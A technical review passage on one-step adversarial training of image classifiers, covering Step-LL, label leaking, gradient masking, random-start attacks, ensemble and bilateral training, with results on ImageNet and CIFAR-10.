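To prevent label leaking, Kurakin and colleagues proposed using an attack that ignores the true label, such as Step-LL. A network trained and tested with Step-LL under the same settings as the FGSM network scored 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% on adversarial images at 16/255, so the attack no longer improved accuracy. This protection is weaker with fewer classes because the least likely class can hint at the correct one, a problem that came up on CIFAR-10 in 2018. A network that cannot use leaked labels may still be vulnerable in other ways, as the iterative attacks on ImageNet had shown.

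Iterative attacks that use the true label did not cause the effect either, presumably because successive gradients produce more varied patterns. For single-step tests, Kurakin and colleagues suggested replacing the true label with the network's predicted class.

### A random target does as well

If Step-LL helps because it leaves out the true label, the target need not be the least likely class. An appendix to the 2016 paper compares several one-step methods after 90,000 updates. The rows below use FGSM with the true label as the test attack.

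| Training perturbation | Clean | FGSM at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 36.7% |
| Random noise, every pixel moved by the full radius | 76.5% | 32.7% |
| FGSM with the predicted class | 76.4% | 40.0% |
| FGSM with the true class | 74.9% | 83.2% |
| Step towards a random class | 76.4% | 72.5% |
| Step-LL | 76.3% | 72.2% |

The random target scored 0.3 points higher than the least-likely one at 16/255. With 50,000 test images, each score has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, so the two are effectively tied. They are also within 0.3 points of each other at the three smaller radii. Kurakin and colleagues recommended either method for training and used Step-LL for their final experiments.

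On this evidence, choosing the least likely class had no advantage over choosing a random one on ImageNet. A random target is also simpler, because a program can draw it without running the network. A class drawn at random from a thousand will usually look nothing like the image, so both methods push towards dissimilar classes, and the comparison is less informative about similar ones.

Training with random noise of the same size gave no protection, so the gain from least-likely-class steps must have depended on the direction of the gradient. Training with FGSM on the predicted class barely helped either, although Kurakin and colleagues recommended that method for testing. Leaving out the true label was therefore not enough to make a one-step method useful for training. Label leaking inflates the 83.2% for ordinary FGSM, so that figure is a poor measure of robustness.

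### The transfer argument

To address the failure against multi-step attacks, Kurakin and colleagues also trained on iterative examples. This took a lot of computation, did not make the network more robust and significantly reduced its accuracy on clean images. They suggested that a network might need to be much larger to resist such a broad class of perturbations.

Kurakin and colleagues then argued that the weakness might matter less in practice, because an attacker without the network's weights has to rely on perturbations transferred from another network. To measure how often these work, they attacked four ordinary, undefended networks at 16/255, using 1,000 images for each pair of source and target networks. They counted only images on which the attack had fooled the source network. Between two Inception v3 networks that differed in their random initialisation, 56% of these FGSM examples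 also fooled the second network, compared with 46% for the untargeted iterative attack and 13% for the iterative least-likely-class attack.

The trained network could thus resist the attack that transferred best, while the attacks that defeated it transferred worst. Kurakin and colleagues called this indirect robustness against attackers who don't have the network's weights.

Their own data only partly support the argument. When they counted every altered image, including those that had failed to fool the source network, the second network's error rate was 52% under transferred FGSM and 51% under the untargeted iterative attack. Only the iterative least-likely attack was clearly weaker, at 32%. For comparison, an undefended Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of clean images. Most of the difference seems to come from the distant target rather than the number of steps. The experiment also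 measured transfer only between undefended networks, so it did not test how a transferred one-step attack would affect a network trained on Step-LL. Tramèr and colleagues ran that test in 2017 and found that the indirect protection failed.

### How multi-step training reached ImageNet

Two members of the 2016 team later returned to multi-step training. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained Inception v3 with targeted PGD for about six days on 53 machines with one GPU each. They noted that the 2016 iterative attack started from the clean image, whereas PGD starts from a random point and is stronger. At 16/255, the new network's lowest accuracy under a set of white-box attacks was 3.9%, only slightly above the Step-LL network's 1.5%.

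Kannan and colleagues reported a much higher accuracy of 27.9% after adding logit pairing, which penalizes differences between the network's outputs for the clean and altered versions of an image. Engstrom and colleagues attacked the publicly released model with more PGD steps and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. The developers replied that their published figures came from unreleased models.

Xie, Wu and colleagues obtained the first result that held up under a very long attack in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018). They trained only on altered images, using 30 steps of PGD towards random classes at a radius of 16/255, with a random start in 80% of batches. Training a ResNet-152, a much deeper network than Inception v3, took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs. Its accuracy was 52.5% under a 10-step attack and 39.2% under a 2,000-step attack. Adding layers designed to remove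 noise from the network's internal features raised these figures to 55.7% and 42.6%.

The test attacks also aimed at random classes, which makes them easier to resist than untargeted ones. Even so, the contrast with the 2016 results is large. Multi-step training also reduced clean accuracy much more, lowering the plain ResNet-152's from 78.9% to 62.3%, while Step-LL training had lowered Inception v3's by less than one percentage point.

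More recent networks usually train at a smaller radius. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used four ImageNet classifiers trained with three-step PGD at 4/255. Under AutoAttack at that radius, accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images ranged from 42.2% for a ResNet-101 to 62.3% for Swin-L, a large vision transformer. Swin-L's accuracy on the clean images was 79.7%. The 2016 Step-LL network scored 7.5% at 4/255 under an attack of only five steps.

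## ImageNet, 2017: a random start defeats the same network

Kurakin and colleagues had hoped that their network's resistance to one-step attacks would protect it from attackers without its weights. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2016 paper, retested the network and found that much of its apparent robustness came from gradients that misled the attack. An attacker who first moved the image a short distance at random could defeat the network with a single gradient.

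### Two ways to reach a low training loss

One-step training replaces the inner maximum of the min-max problem with the loss after a single step. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a sufficiently flexible network can make this loss small in two very different ways. Write δ₁ for the one-step perturbation. In the robust solution, no perturbation in the ball does much harm:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_1, y) \approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx 0$$

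In the other solution, which they call a degenerate minimum, harmful perturbations still exist but the single step misses them:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_1, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The training loss is low in both cases, so it gives no sign of which solution the network has reached.

In gradient masking, the loss curves so sharply close to the image that a single gradient step fails to find a harmful perturbation. For example, suppose an image has one pixel, and the network misclassifies the image if that pixel darkens by ε. The loss rises towards brighter values in a narrow band around the original brightness, and towards darker values everywhere else. FGSM takes its gradient inside the band, so it brightens the pixel and causes no error. A gradient taken just outside the band would have pointed towards darker values.

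One-step training can produce such a surface because the network's weights determine the perturbation as well as the loss. Changing the weights so that the attack produces weaker perturbations lowers the training loss just as well as making the network resist strong ones. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective in a way its designer did not intend.

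### Evidence of masking in the 2016 network

Tramèr and colleagues first measured how close Step-LL came to the maximum loss in the ball, which they estimated with an iterative attack. Over 1,000 test images, Step-LL reached on average 19% of that loss on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the 2016 network. (The paper's wording is "within 19%" of the optimum, but the fall to 7% indicates a weaker attack only if the figure is a ratio.) The ratio fell from 17% to 8% on a second architecture, Inception ResNet v2, when they trained it in the same way.

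The direction of the step also became less useful. The cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations averaged 0.13 on the ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 on the 2016 network. A value of 1 means that two perturbations point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. If both attacks moved every pixel by the full radius, they would have moved 56.5% and 51% of pixels in the same direction on the two networks, respectively, compared with 50% by chance.

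The average gradient norm was larger on the 2016 network than on the ordinary one, 0.17 against 0.10, so a flat loss surface, which might have been a sign of real robustness, does not explain why a single step did so little damage. The loss was steep near the images, but in directions that did not lead to much higher loss further out.

The strongest evidence that training weakened the attack itself comes from tests on other networks. Tramèr and colleagues computed Step-LL perturbations on the ordinary Inception v3 and on the 2016 network, then applied both sets to undefended networks. Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of images with perturbations from the ordinary network and 31.1% with those from the 2016 network. For Inception ResNet v2, the figures were 38.0% and 30.8%. If the 2016 network had only learned to resist Step-LL perturbations, the ones computed on it should have fooled the undefended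 networks about as often as those from the ordinary network.

Adversarial training does not always have this effect. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained ImageNet networks with the "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues. Undefended networks classified 26.6% of images correctly under perturbations transferred from these networks and 32.9% under perturbations from ordinarily trained networks, so the adversarially trained sources produced the stronger attack. The comparison with 2017 is loose because Awad and colleagues used a multi-step attack, and sharp curvature near the image hinders multi-step attacks less than one-step attacks.

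Another measurement indicates roughly how many images masking affected. For each of 500 correctly classified images, Tramèr and colleagues searched for up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations that were aligned with the gradient and fooled the network. On the 2016 network, at radii of 10 or more brightness levels, they found none for about 80% of images and at least 90 for most of the others. Yet an iterative attack at 16/255 had reduced this network's accuracy to 1.5%, so perturbations that fooled it must also have existed for most of those 80%.

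### One random step, one gradient

If the misleading curvature lies close to the image, an attacker can avoid it by taking the gradient somewhere else. Tramèr and colleagues built an attack on this idea, R+Step-LL, which makes two moves:

$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(n), \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x' - (\epsilon - \alpha) \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y_{LL})\big)$$

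Here n contains one normally distributed random number per pixel, and the sign of that number determines whether the pixel moves up or down by α. The attack then takes a step of size ε − α towards the least-likely class, using the gradient at the shifted image x′. No pixel can move by more than α + (ε − α) = ε, so the attack requires only clipping to valid brightness values, not projection. An untargeted version, R+FGSM, raises the loss on the correct class instead. Each version computes a single gradient.

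R+Step-LL was a stronger attack than Step-LL on all five networks in the ImageNet tests, which used α = ε/2. If the loss were linear, R+Step-LL would on average be half as effective as Step-LL at that setting. The table gives error rates on 10,000 test images at a radius of 16/256, so a higher rate means a stronger attack.

| Network | Training | Step-LL | R+Step-LL | Two iterative steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
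| Inception v4 | ordinary | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Inception v3 | ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3 (the 2016 network) | Step-LL | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | ordinary | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Step-LL | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The 2016 network misclassified 22.0% of clean images, so Step-LL added fewer than five points to its error, while R+Step-LL added almost 43. The random move also raised the error of the undefended networks by 6 to 10 points, which suggests that even ordinary training leaves the loss less smooth near the data than further away.

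### When a random direction beats the gradient

The last column of the table shows an iterative attack towards the least-likely class that computes two gradients, one at the clean image and one after the first step. R+Step-LL replaces the first step with random signs. On the undefended Inception v3, this weakened the attack, as expected, and the error was 80.0% instead of 86.3%. On the 2016 network, the error was 6.5 points higher with random signs, even though the attack used one gradient instead of two. Each figure has a sampling error of about half a point, so chance can't explain the gap.

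An attacker who first followed the gradient at the clean image therefore did less harm with the next step than one who first moved to a random point nearby. The random move helped because, half the perturbation radius away from the image, the network's gradient again pointed towards harmful perturbations, and one step along it was enough to defeat the network.

The second Step-LL network, Inception ResNet v2, did not show the same reversal. Two iterative steps caused a higher error (41.6%) than R+Step-LL (37.5%), so the gradient at the clean image was still somewhat useful. The network's gradient masking was either milder or extended further from the image.

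Curvature near the data can also obstruct multi-step attacks. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of the 2018 logit-pairing network, which was trained on such attacks. Close to the image, the loss was sometimes bumpier and lower than an ordinary network's. PGD needed more steps to succeed against the logit-pairing network, so using several steps in training or testing does not rule out masking.

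### Transferred perturbations

An attacker without the weights can bypass masked gradients by computing the perturbation on another network. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on the 2016 network itself. Its error rate was 35.2% to 36.3% on Step-LL perturbations computed on three undefended networks, compared with 26.6% on those computed on its own weights. The Step-LL version of Inception ResNet v2 had an error rate of about 30% to 31% on perturbations from undefended networks. On perturbations from its own weights, the rate was 21.4%, less than two points above its error on clean images.

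Step-LL training still gave some protection. Perturbations from Inception v4 caused an error of 43.8% on the undefended Inception v3 and 36.3% on the 2016 network. That is an improvement of 7.5 points, compared with 43 points in the white-box Step-LL test. Tramèr and colleagues therefore advise testing every defence against both white-box and transferred attacks.

The random start makes transferred attacks weaker. R+Step-LL perturbations from the same three undefended networks caused errors of only 30.4% to 31.4% on the 2016 network. This is probably because an undefended network's gradient at the clean image already gives a fairly good attack direction, so using half of the radius for a random step wastes that half.

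### A random start in training

In all these ImageNet experiments, the random start is part of the attack. The 2016 network was trained on Step-LL without a random start, so its failure against R+Step-LL does not show how a network trained with one would perform.

Tramèr and colleagues tried that only on MNIST, and with the untargeted R+FGSM. They trained a small convolutional network for 100 epochs. It classified more than 90% of R+FGSM images correctly, but its accuracy under PGD-20 was 18.0%. Kannan and colleagues reported 93.2% under 40-step PGD for an MNIST network trained on PGD images, at a radius of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. A random start in this form was evidently not enough, though Wong and colleagues later obtained far better results on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise and a different step size.

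One MNIST architecture benefited more from another source of randomness, its input dropout, which deletes some input pixels at random during training. Tramèr and colleagues trained the architecture on FGSM perturbations with and without input dropout, using the predicted class instead of the true label to prevent label leaking.

| Training | Error under FGSM | Error under R+FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with input dropout | 11.6% | 11.1% |
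| FGSM without input dropout | 4.3% | 40.6% |

Without dropout, the network did much better under the attack it had trained on but much worse under the randomised one. Tramèr and colleagues think that dropout made the training perturbations more varied, which makes it harder for a network to defeat them by distorting the loss in one particular way. But dropout brought only marginal gains on the other three architectures, and earlier work had found that it significantly reduced accuracy on ImageNet.

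### Ensemble adversarial training

For ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the training perturbations from other, pretrained networks whose weights stay fixed. The network being trained cannot weaken these perturbations by changing its own loss surface, so it has to learn to classify the altered images.

For each batch, the algorithm picks a source at random from the fixed networks and the network in training. It then replaces half of the images with Step-LL versions computed on that source without a random start. With two fixed networks, a third of the perturbations still come from the gradients of the network in training, and with three, a quarter do.

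The method can require less computation per batch than ordinary one-step training because it can use perturbations computed in advance on the fixed networks. But training takes longer to converge. The Inception v3 versions needed 280 epochs, compared with 187 for the 2016 network.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the networks with 20 attacks transferred from three architectures that had not served as sources. The attacks included one-step and iterative methods, with and without random starts. The last column shows the error under the most damaging attack at a radius of 16/256.

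| Network | Training | Clean error | White-box Step-LL | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Step-LL | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | ensemble, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | ensemble, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
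| Inception ResNet v2 | Step-LL | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | ensemble, two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training lowered the worst transferred error by about seven points on both architectures but raised the error on clean images by 0.4 to 2.2 points. Adding a third fixed network to the Inception v3 version lowered the worst transferred error by only another 0.6 points and raised the white-box Step-LL error by 13. Most of the benefit thus came from generating perturbations on networks other than the one being trained, rather than from adding more of those networks.

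The gradients also became more informative. Step-LL reached 13% of the iterative attack's loss with two fixed networks and 18% with three, close to the 19% it reached on an ordinary Inception v3. A two-step iterative attack was again stronger than R+Step-LL.

However, the networks were no more robust to strong white-box attacks than the 2016 network. Their error rates under R+Step-LL and the iterative least-likely attack were similar. Kannan and colleagues tested both the ensemble-trained Inception v3 and the 2016 network against a set of targeted white-box attacks, and their lowest accuracies were 1.3% and 1.5% respectively. Ensemble training had largely undone the masking but had not reached the robust solution.

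*Simultaneous Adversarial Training* (Liao, 2018) reports a similar result for two networks that estimated age from photographs of faces. Each trained on clean images and on perturbations computed only on the other network. Liao calls the attack R+Step-LL, but the printed formula uses the true label, which makes it the untargeted R+FGSM. The networks came close to their clean accuracy on each other's perturbations, but their accuracy under white-box attacks rose only from 4.3% to 7.2% and from 8.8% to 12.6%. Perturbations computed on them remained about as effective against an undefended network, which is evidence against masking.

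### Stronger transferred attacks

Tramèr and colleagues proved a bound on the error of an ensemble-trained network under future transferred attacks. The bound is useful only if those attacks are not much stronger, on average, than the ones in training. This condition seemed to hold at first. Their Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition on defences, with 95.3% accuracy under the other participants' attacks. The organisers had chosen easy images, on which the network scored 97.9% without any attack.

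In March 2018, Kannan and colleagues computed iterative perturbations on their logit-pairing network and used them to reduce the accuracy of the ensemble-trained Inception v3 from 66.6% to 47.1%. They suspected that the 2017 tests had been too mild because every source network had trained on attacks of at most one or two steps. Logit pairing was later defeated as a defence, but that does not affect this result, which depends only on the perturbations having fooled the ensemble-trained network. Multi-step training did not yet defend better against transferred attacks, as the PGD-trained Inception v3 of Kannan and colleagues scored 36.5% under the worst one they tried.

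That changed as multi-step training on ImageNet improved. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Dong, Fu and colleagues compared eight ImageNet models, including the ensemble-trained Inception v3 and the PGD-trained network with denoising layers from Xie and colleagues. The PGD-trained network was the most robust under white-box attacks, but its clean accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 73.5% for the ensemble-trained network. In April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues added a note to their paper, reporting that a newer transferred attack had cut their best network's accuracy to 22% and that multi-step training had superseded their method against both white-box and transferred attacks.

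## CIFAR-10, 2018: least-likely, most confusing and untargeted steps compared

The ImageNet experiments did not show how robust a network would be after training on least-likely-class steps with a random start. Wang and Zhang tested this on CIFAR-10 in 2018, comparing least-likely-class steps with untargeted steps and with steps towards the most confusing class, which is the most likely wrong answer. The random start kept least-likely-class training from failing completely, but training on the other two kinds of step produced much more robust networks.

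### Six one-step trainings

Wang and Zhang, then at Baidu Research, presented the work at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2019. They trained six copies of WRN-28-10, a 28-layer image classifier, at a radius of 8/255. The copies differed only in the kind of step and whether it had a random start. All the test attacks in the table are untargeted and use the same radius. The transferred attack is FGSM computed on an undefended network, and the last row is the paper's own PGD-7 baseline.

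| Training step | Random start | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | Transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | no | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 56.2% |
| Least-likely | no | 92.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% | 80.9% |
| Most confusing | no | 86.4% | 70.7% | 40.3% | 84.3% |
| Untargeted | yes | 89.8% | 55.8% | 48.0% | 88.0% |
| Least-likely | yes | 91.4% | 46.6% | 36.0% | 88.2% |
| Most confusing | yes | 89.9% | 62.6% | 48.4% | 87.1% |
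| PGD-7 | yes | 88.0% | 57.0% | 51.2% | not given |

Without a random start, the least-likely-class and untargeted networks both scored higher under FGSM than on clean images and classified nothing correctly under PGD-7. Adding noise before computing the FGSM gradient lowered their accuracy from 97.9% to 86.2% and from 99.1% to 68.6%, respectively. On the other four one-step networks, the same noise weakened the attack and raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points. The two failed networks had evidently adapted to perturbations computed at the clean image.

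The network trained with least-likely-class steps reached 36.0% accuracy under PGD-7 with a random start, about 15 points below the PGD-trained baseline, and 34.1% when the attack started from the clean image. The untargeted and most-confusing networks came within about three points of the baseline under PGD-7. Under PGD-20, they scored 42.9% and 43.4% respectively, between four and five points below the baseline's 47.6%. Wang and Zhang give no PGD-20 result for the least-likely-class network.

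The most confusing target gave a more robust network without a random start (40.3%) than the least-likely target did with one. The two best one-step networks differ by 0.4 points, which is less than the sampling error of about half a point. The 12-point gap between them and the least-likely-class network is far too large to be sampling error. It could still depend on the training run, since Wang and Zhang report averages over three runs only for later experiments, where the averages differed from the single-run figures by less than a point. The comparison also covers only one architecture, one dataset and one radius.

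### A weak attack in training

Wang and Zhang suspected that least-likely-class training gives poor results because the attack is weak. To check, they ran all three one-step attacks on the three networks trained with a random start. The attacks in this table have no random start.

| Network's training step | Clean | Untargeted attack | Most confusing | Least-likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 89.8% | 55.8% | 55.4% | 75.5% |
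| Least-likely | 91.4% | 46.6% | 44.0% | 70.7% |
| Most confusing | 89.9% | 62.6% | 63.9% | 80.1% |

The attack towards the most confusing class was about as strong as untargeted FGSM. The least-likely-class attack was much weaker. On the network trained with untargeted steps, it lowered accuracy by 14 points, compared with 34 for untargeted FGSM. Wang and Zhang argue that this is because a small change can rarely turn an image into something that looks completely different. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* had originally chosen the least-likely class because of that dissimilarity.

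More surprisingly, the last column shows that the network trained on least-likely-class steps was the least robust of the three against those same steps. It scored 70.7%, while the two networks not trained on this attack scored 75.5% and 80.1%. Training on the stronger attacks thus gave better protection even against the weaker one. The least-likely-class network also had the highest clean accuracy, which is consistent with training on a weaker attack.

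The logit algebra gives the same ranking, because the least-likely-class step raises a class whose logit starts far below that of the leading class. It may also explain why the untargeted and most-confusing columns agree so closely. If the most confusing class holds most of the probability not assigned to the correct class, the two steps have nearly the same signs.

In the same paper, Wang and Zhang also trained a network on a slightly weaker attack, with two PGD steps of eight brightness levels each instead of the usual seven steps of two levels. The network scored 46.2% under PGD-100, close to the baseline's 47.2%, and they concluded that a stronger training attack does not necessarily give a more robust network. However, the two attacks differed little in strength. The baseline network kept 53.0% accuracy under the two-step attack and 51.2% under the seven-step attack. The difference between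 the least-likely-class attack and FGSM was much larger, since the former left the networks in the table with 17.5 to 24.1 points more accuracy. Wang and Zhang's result is therefore compatible with the finding that the least-likely-class attack did a lot of harm to training.

### How strong attacks choose their targets

Targeting a particular class does not in itself weaken an attack. Croce and Hein compared untargeted attacks with versions that target each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version of their main attack found more adversarial examples in 35 of 36 comparisons. The targeted version of another attack, FAB, did so in 29 of 32. However, these targeted attacks get nine attempts per image, while one-step training gets only one and must choose its target in advance.

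Carlini and Wagner measured the difficulty of a target directly, by attacking every wrong class and recording which was easiest and which was hardest. Using the predicted probability instead is a shortcut, and it can mislead. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, worked out the best target for a linear classifier. If an attacker wants the shortest perturbation in ordinary straight-line distance, the best target is the wrong class k with the smallest value of

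$$\frac{z_y - z_k}{\lVert \nabla z_y - \nabla z_k \rVert}$$

The numerator is the gap in scores that the attack has to close. The denominator is the rate at which the gap closes as the image moves in the best direction. For the l-infinity ball, the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient difference, and the argument is the same. The least-likely class has the largest numerator, so it can be the best target only if its gap also closes faster than any other class's.

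On real networks, Melamed and colleagues found a few ImageNet images on which AutoAttack failed but an attack targeting a lower-ranked class succeeded. In two of their examples, the successful targets had the 18th and 52nd highest scores, still near the top of the 1,000 classes. Their method normally picks nine targets from the 100 highest-scoring classes. When they let it choose from all 1,000 on a large vision transformer, robust accuracy stayed at 59.84%, so adding the other 900 classes, including the least likely one, did not strengthen the attack. This evidence comes from multi-step attacks on networks that had already undergone adversarial training, but it supports Wang and Zhang's view that the least-likely class is a poor target.

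### How a target that ignores the label can still leak it

Kurakin and colleagues recommended least-likely-class steps partly because the formula does not use the true label, and their ImageNet network showed no label leaking. Wang and Zhang's result on CIFAR-10 was therefore unexpected. Wang and Zhang do use the label to ensure that the target is a wrong class, but this rarely changes the target once the network has learned to classify.

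The same thing had already happened without that exclusion. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 using Step-LL without a random start. They followed the ImageNet recipe closely, including its random radii and its batches in which half the images were altered. The network scored 92.3% on clean images and 95.2% under FGSM at 16/255, but 9.2% under an untargeted iterative attack at only 4/255. The ImageNet network trained on Step-LL had scored four points lower under FGSM than on clean images. Randomising the radius and mixing in clean images therefore did not prevent leaking on CIFAR-10.

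A likely explanation follows from the logit algebra. When the network confidently classifies an image correctly, the least-likely-class direction is close to ∇z_LL − ∇z_y. The term −∇z_y lowers the score of the correct class y, even though the attack isn't given the label, because the network's own prediction takes its place. FGSM perturbations contain the same term, so a network that learns to recognise it in one kind of perturbation could also recognise it in the other. In a related result, Na and colleagues found that the loss gradients at an image's Step-LL and FGSM versions remained strongly correlated, even at large radii.

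If this account is right, a Step-LL perturbation should not correct the network's mistakes, because it can reveal only what the network already predicts. FGSM can correct them because it uses the true label. Na and colleagues' results fit this prediction. Their network scored 90.7% under Step-LL at 16/255, slightly below its clean accuracy, and exceeded its clean accuracy only under FGSM. The account also fits the clean accuracies of Wang and Zhang's two failed networks. Untargeted training reduced clean accuracy to 55.2%, perhaps because the perturbations revealed the label whether or not the network recognised the image. Clean accuracy stayed at 92.6% in least-likely-class training, where the perturbation is informative only if the network classifies the clean image correctly.

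The choice of target may provide a second clue. In *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022) tested how well one can infer a network's original prediction from the class it predicts after an attack. They used three ordinary classifiers and Places365, a collection of scene photographs in 365 classes. They recorded which original classes led to which adversarial classes in half of the validation images, then used these records to guess the original classes of the other half. With least-likely-class FGSM, the first guess was right for about 6% of images, and one of the first five was right for about 18%. With random targets, the figures were about 0.3% and 1.4%, roughly chance level.

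The least-likely class therefore depends systematically on the original class. In a ten-class dataset, this could be a substantial hint, since even a randomly chosen wrong class rules out one of the ten labels. Li and colleagues did not test CIFAR-10 or train any network on these attacks, so applying their finding to CIFAR-10 is an inference. Information in the target also cannot be the whole explanation. In the same study, untargeted FGSM made the original class easier to recover, and the first guess was right for about 16% of images. The attack most often ended in the class ranked second on the clean image, which is the most confusing class when the network is right. Yet Wang and Zhang's network trained towards the most confusing class showed no label leaking, even without a random start.

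Na and colleagues explain leaking through the shape of the loss surface instead. On a 20-layer network trained with Step-LL, they compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at its FGSM version. For perturbations of between one and three brightness levels, the correlation was slightly negative, so moving further along the original gradient lowers the loss and makes the image easier to classify. The loss would also fall if the network were identifying the class from the perturbation, so this result doesn't rule out that explanation. He and colleagues call the ability to identify the class this way self-fitting, because the label information comes from attacking the network itself, and they observed it when the step size was close to the radius.

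A random start interferes with this process by varying the perturbation for the same image and class. It changes how far each pixel moves and, because the gradient is computed at a different point each time, can also change the direction. The network therefore sees many different patterns, which are presumably harder to learn than one fixed pattern. The noise does not hide the signs of the gradient step, because with uniform noise and a step of size ε, the step is always at least as large as the noise. Each pixel ends up either shifted from its original value in the direction of the gradient step or exactly at its original value.

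None of this explains why the untargeted network failed without a random start while the most-confusing network did not. The two steps should be nearly identical for confidently classified images, so the difference may come from images the network misclassifies, or from chance in single training runs.

### Larger radii

Even with a random start and the most confusing target, one-step training led to severe label leaking and gradient masking on ImageNet, where Wang and Zhang trained and tested at a radius of 16/255. They saw similar problems at radii of 12/255 and 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. For ImageNet, they therefore took two steps of 8/255 each towards the most confusing class.

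This training took about two days on eight GPUs. The resulting ResNet-152 scored 63.9% on clean images and 7.4% under untargeted PGD-100. The network that Xie and colleagues had trained with 30 steps scored almost the same, at 62.3% and 7.3%. Under 100-step attacks towards random classes, the ResNet-152 scored 26.6% and the earlier network 41.7%. Xie and colleagues had trained on randomly targeted attacks, which may explain part of that gap. The ImageNet results also depend on a second technique, since Wang and Zhang report that two-step training performed very badly without it.

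### Perturbed labels and AutoAttack

The second technique alters the label as well as the image, which is why Wang and Zhang call their full method bilateral adversarial training. Ordinary training gives the true class a weight of 1 and every other class 0. Bilateral training moves part of that weight to the wrong classes, giving more to those with lower predicted probabilities and almost none to the most confusing class. On CIFAR-10, the true class keeps at least nine times as much weight as any other. Spreading the moved weight evenly instead gives label smoothing, a common technique in ordinary training.

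None of the six networks in the main comparison used altered labels. Adding altered labels to most-confusing-class training with a random start raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 43.4% to 55.3%, compared with 47.6% for the PGD-7 baseline. Adding them to PGD-7 training raised that baseline to 53.2%, so most of the full method's apparent advantage over PGD training came from the labels. Wang and Zhang got their highest scores, averaging 66.9% under PGD-20, by training at 4/255 and testing at 8/255.

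Croce and Hein got much lower scores when they ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on two of the published networks trained at 4/255. Accuracy fell from the reported 66.9% to 26.93% on one and from 58.6% to 29.35% on the other, compared with 44.04% for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. On the first network, accuracy was 69.62% under AutoAttack's untargeted PGD variant but 29.73% under the variant that targets each wrong class in turn.

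Part of the shortfall could come from training at half the test radius. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) avoids that problem by testing a version of bilateral training that uses a radius of 8/255. The resulting network scored 61.20% under PGD and 36.61% under AutoAttack, while a PGD-trained network scored 45.32% and 44.45%.

The paper attributes the false robustness to a conflict between two parts of the attack. An attacker can cause a mistake by lowering the score of the correct class or raising the score of a wrong one. Label smoothing encourages equal scores for all the wrong classes, which tends to shrink their gradients. The part that lowers the correct class's score then dominates the attack and can lead it in a poor direction. In a separate test, smoothing the labels in PGD training raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but it did not improve accuracy under an attack that first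 follows each part separately (44.70% without smoothing, 44.54% with it).

The usual checks for gradient masking did not reveal the problem. On the bilateral network, PGD was stronger than FGSM, transferred attacks were weaker than white-box ones, and 100,000 random points around each of 1,000 images included no adversarial examples that PGD had missed. The six networks in the main comparison were trained on ordinary labels, so this cause should not affect them. But neither Wang and Zhang nor Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the least-likely-class network, and its 36.0% accuracy under PGD-7 is only an upper bound on its robustness.

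## CIFAR-10, 2020: random-start FGSM reported as equal to PGD

In 2018, Wang and Zhang trained a network on untargeted FGSM with a random start, and its accuracy under PGD-7 came within about three points of their PGD baseline. In 2020, Wong and colleagues arrived at nearly the same method by a different route and made the stronger claim that one-step training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. Their attack is always untargeted. The random start did make one-step training work at 8/255, but PGD training on the same fast schedule produced a network almost five points more robust.

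### From "free" training to a random start

The idea came from the "free" training of Shafahi and colleagues, which takes m full-size attack steps on each batch and updates the weights at each step. The last perturbation becomes the starting point for the next batch, even though that batch contains different images.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, free training's accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 33.9% with m = 2 to 46.8% with m = 8, while its clean accuracy fell from 91.5% to 86.0%. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 45.8% under PGD-20. With ten random restarts of the attack, free training scored 46.3% and PGD training scored 45.5%. On CIFAR-100, free training scored 25.9%, compared with 22.8% for a PGD-7 network that Shafahi and colleagues trained themselves.

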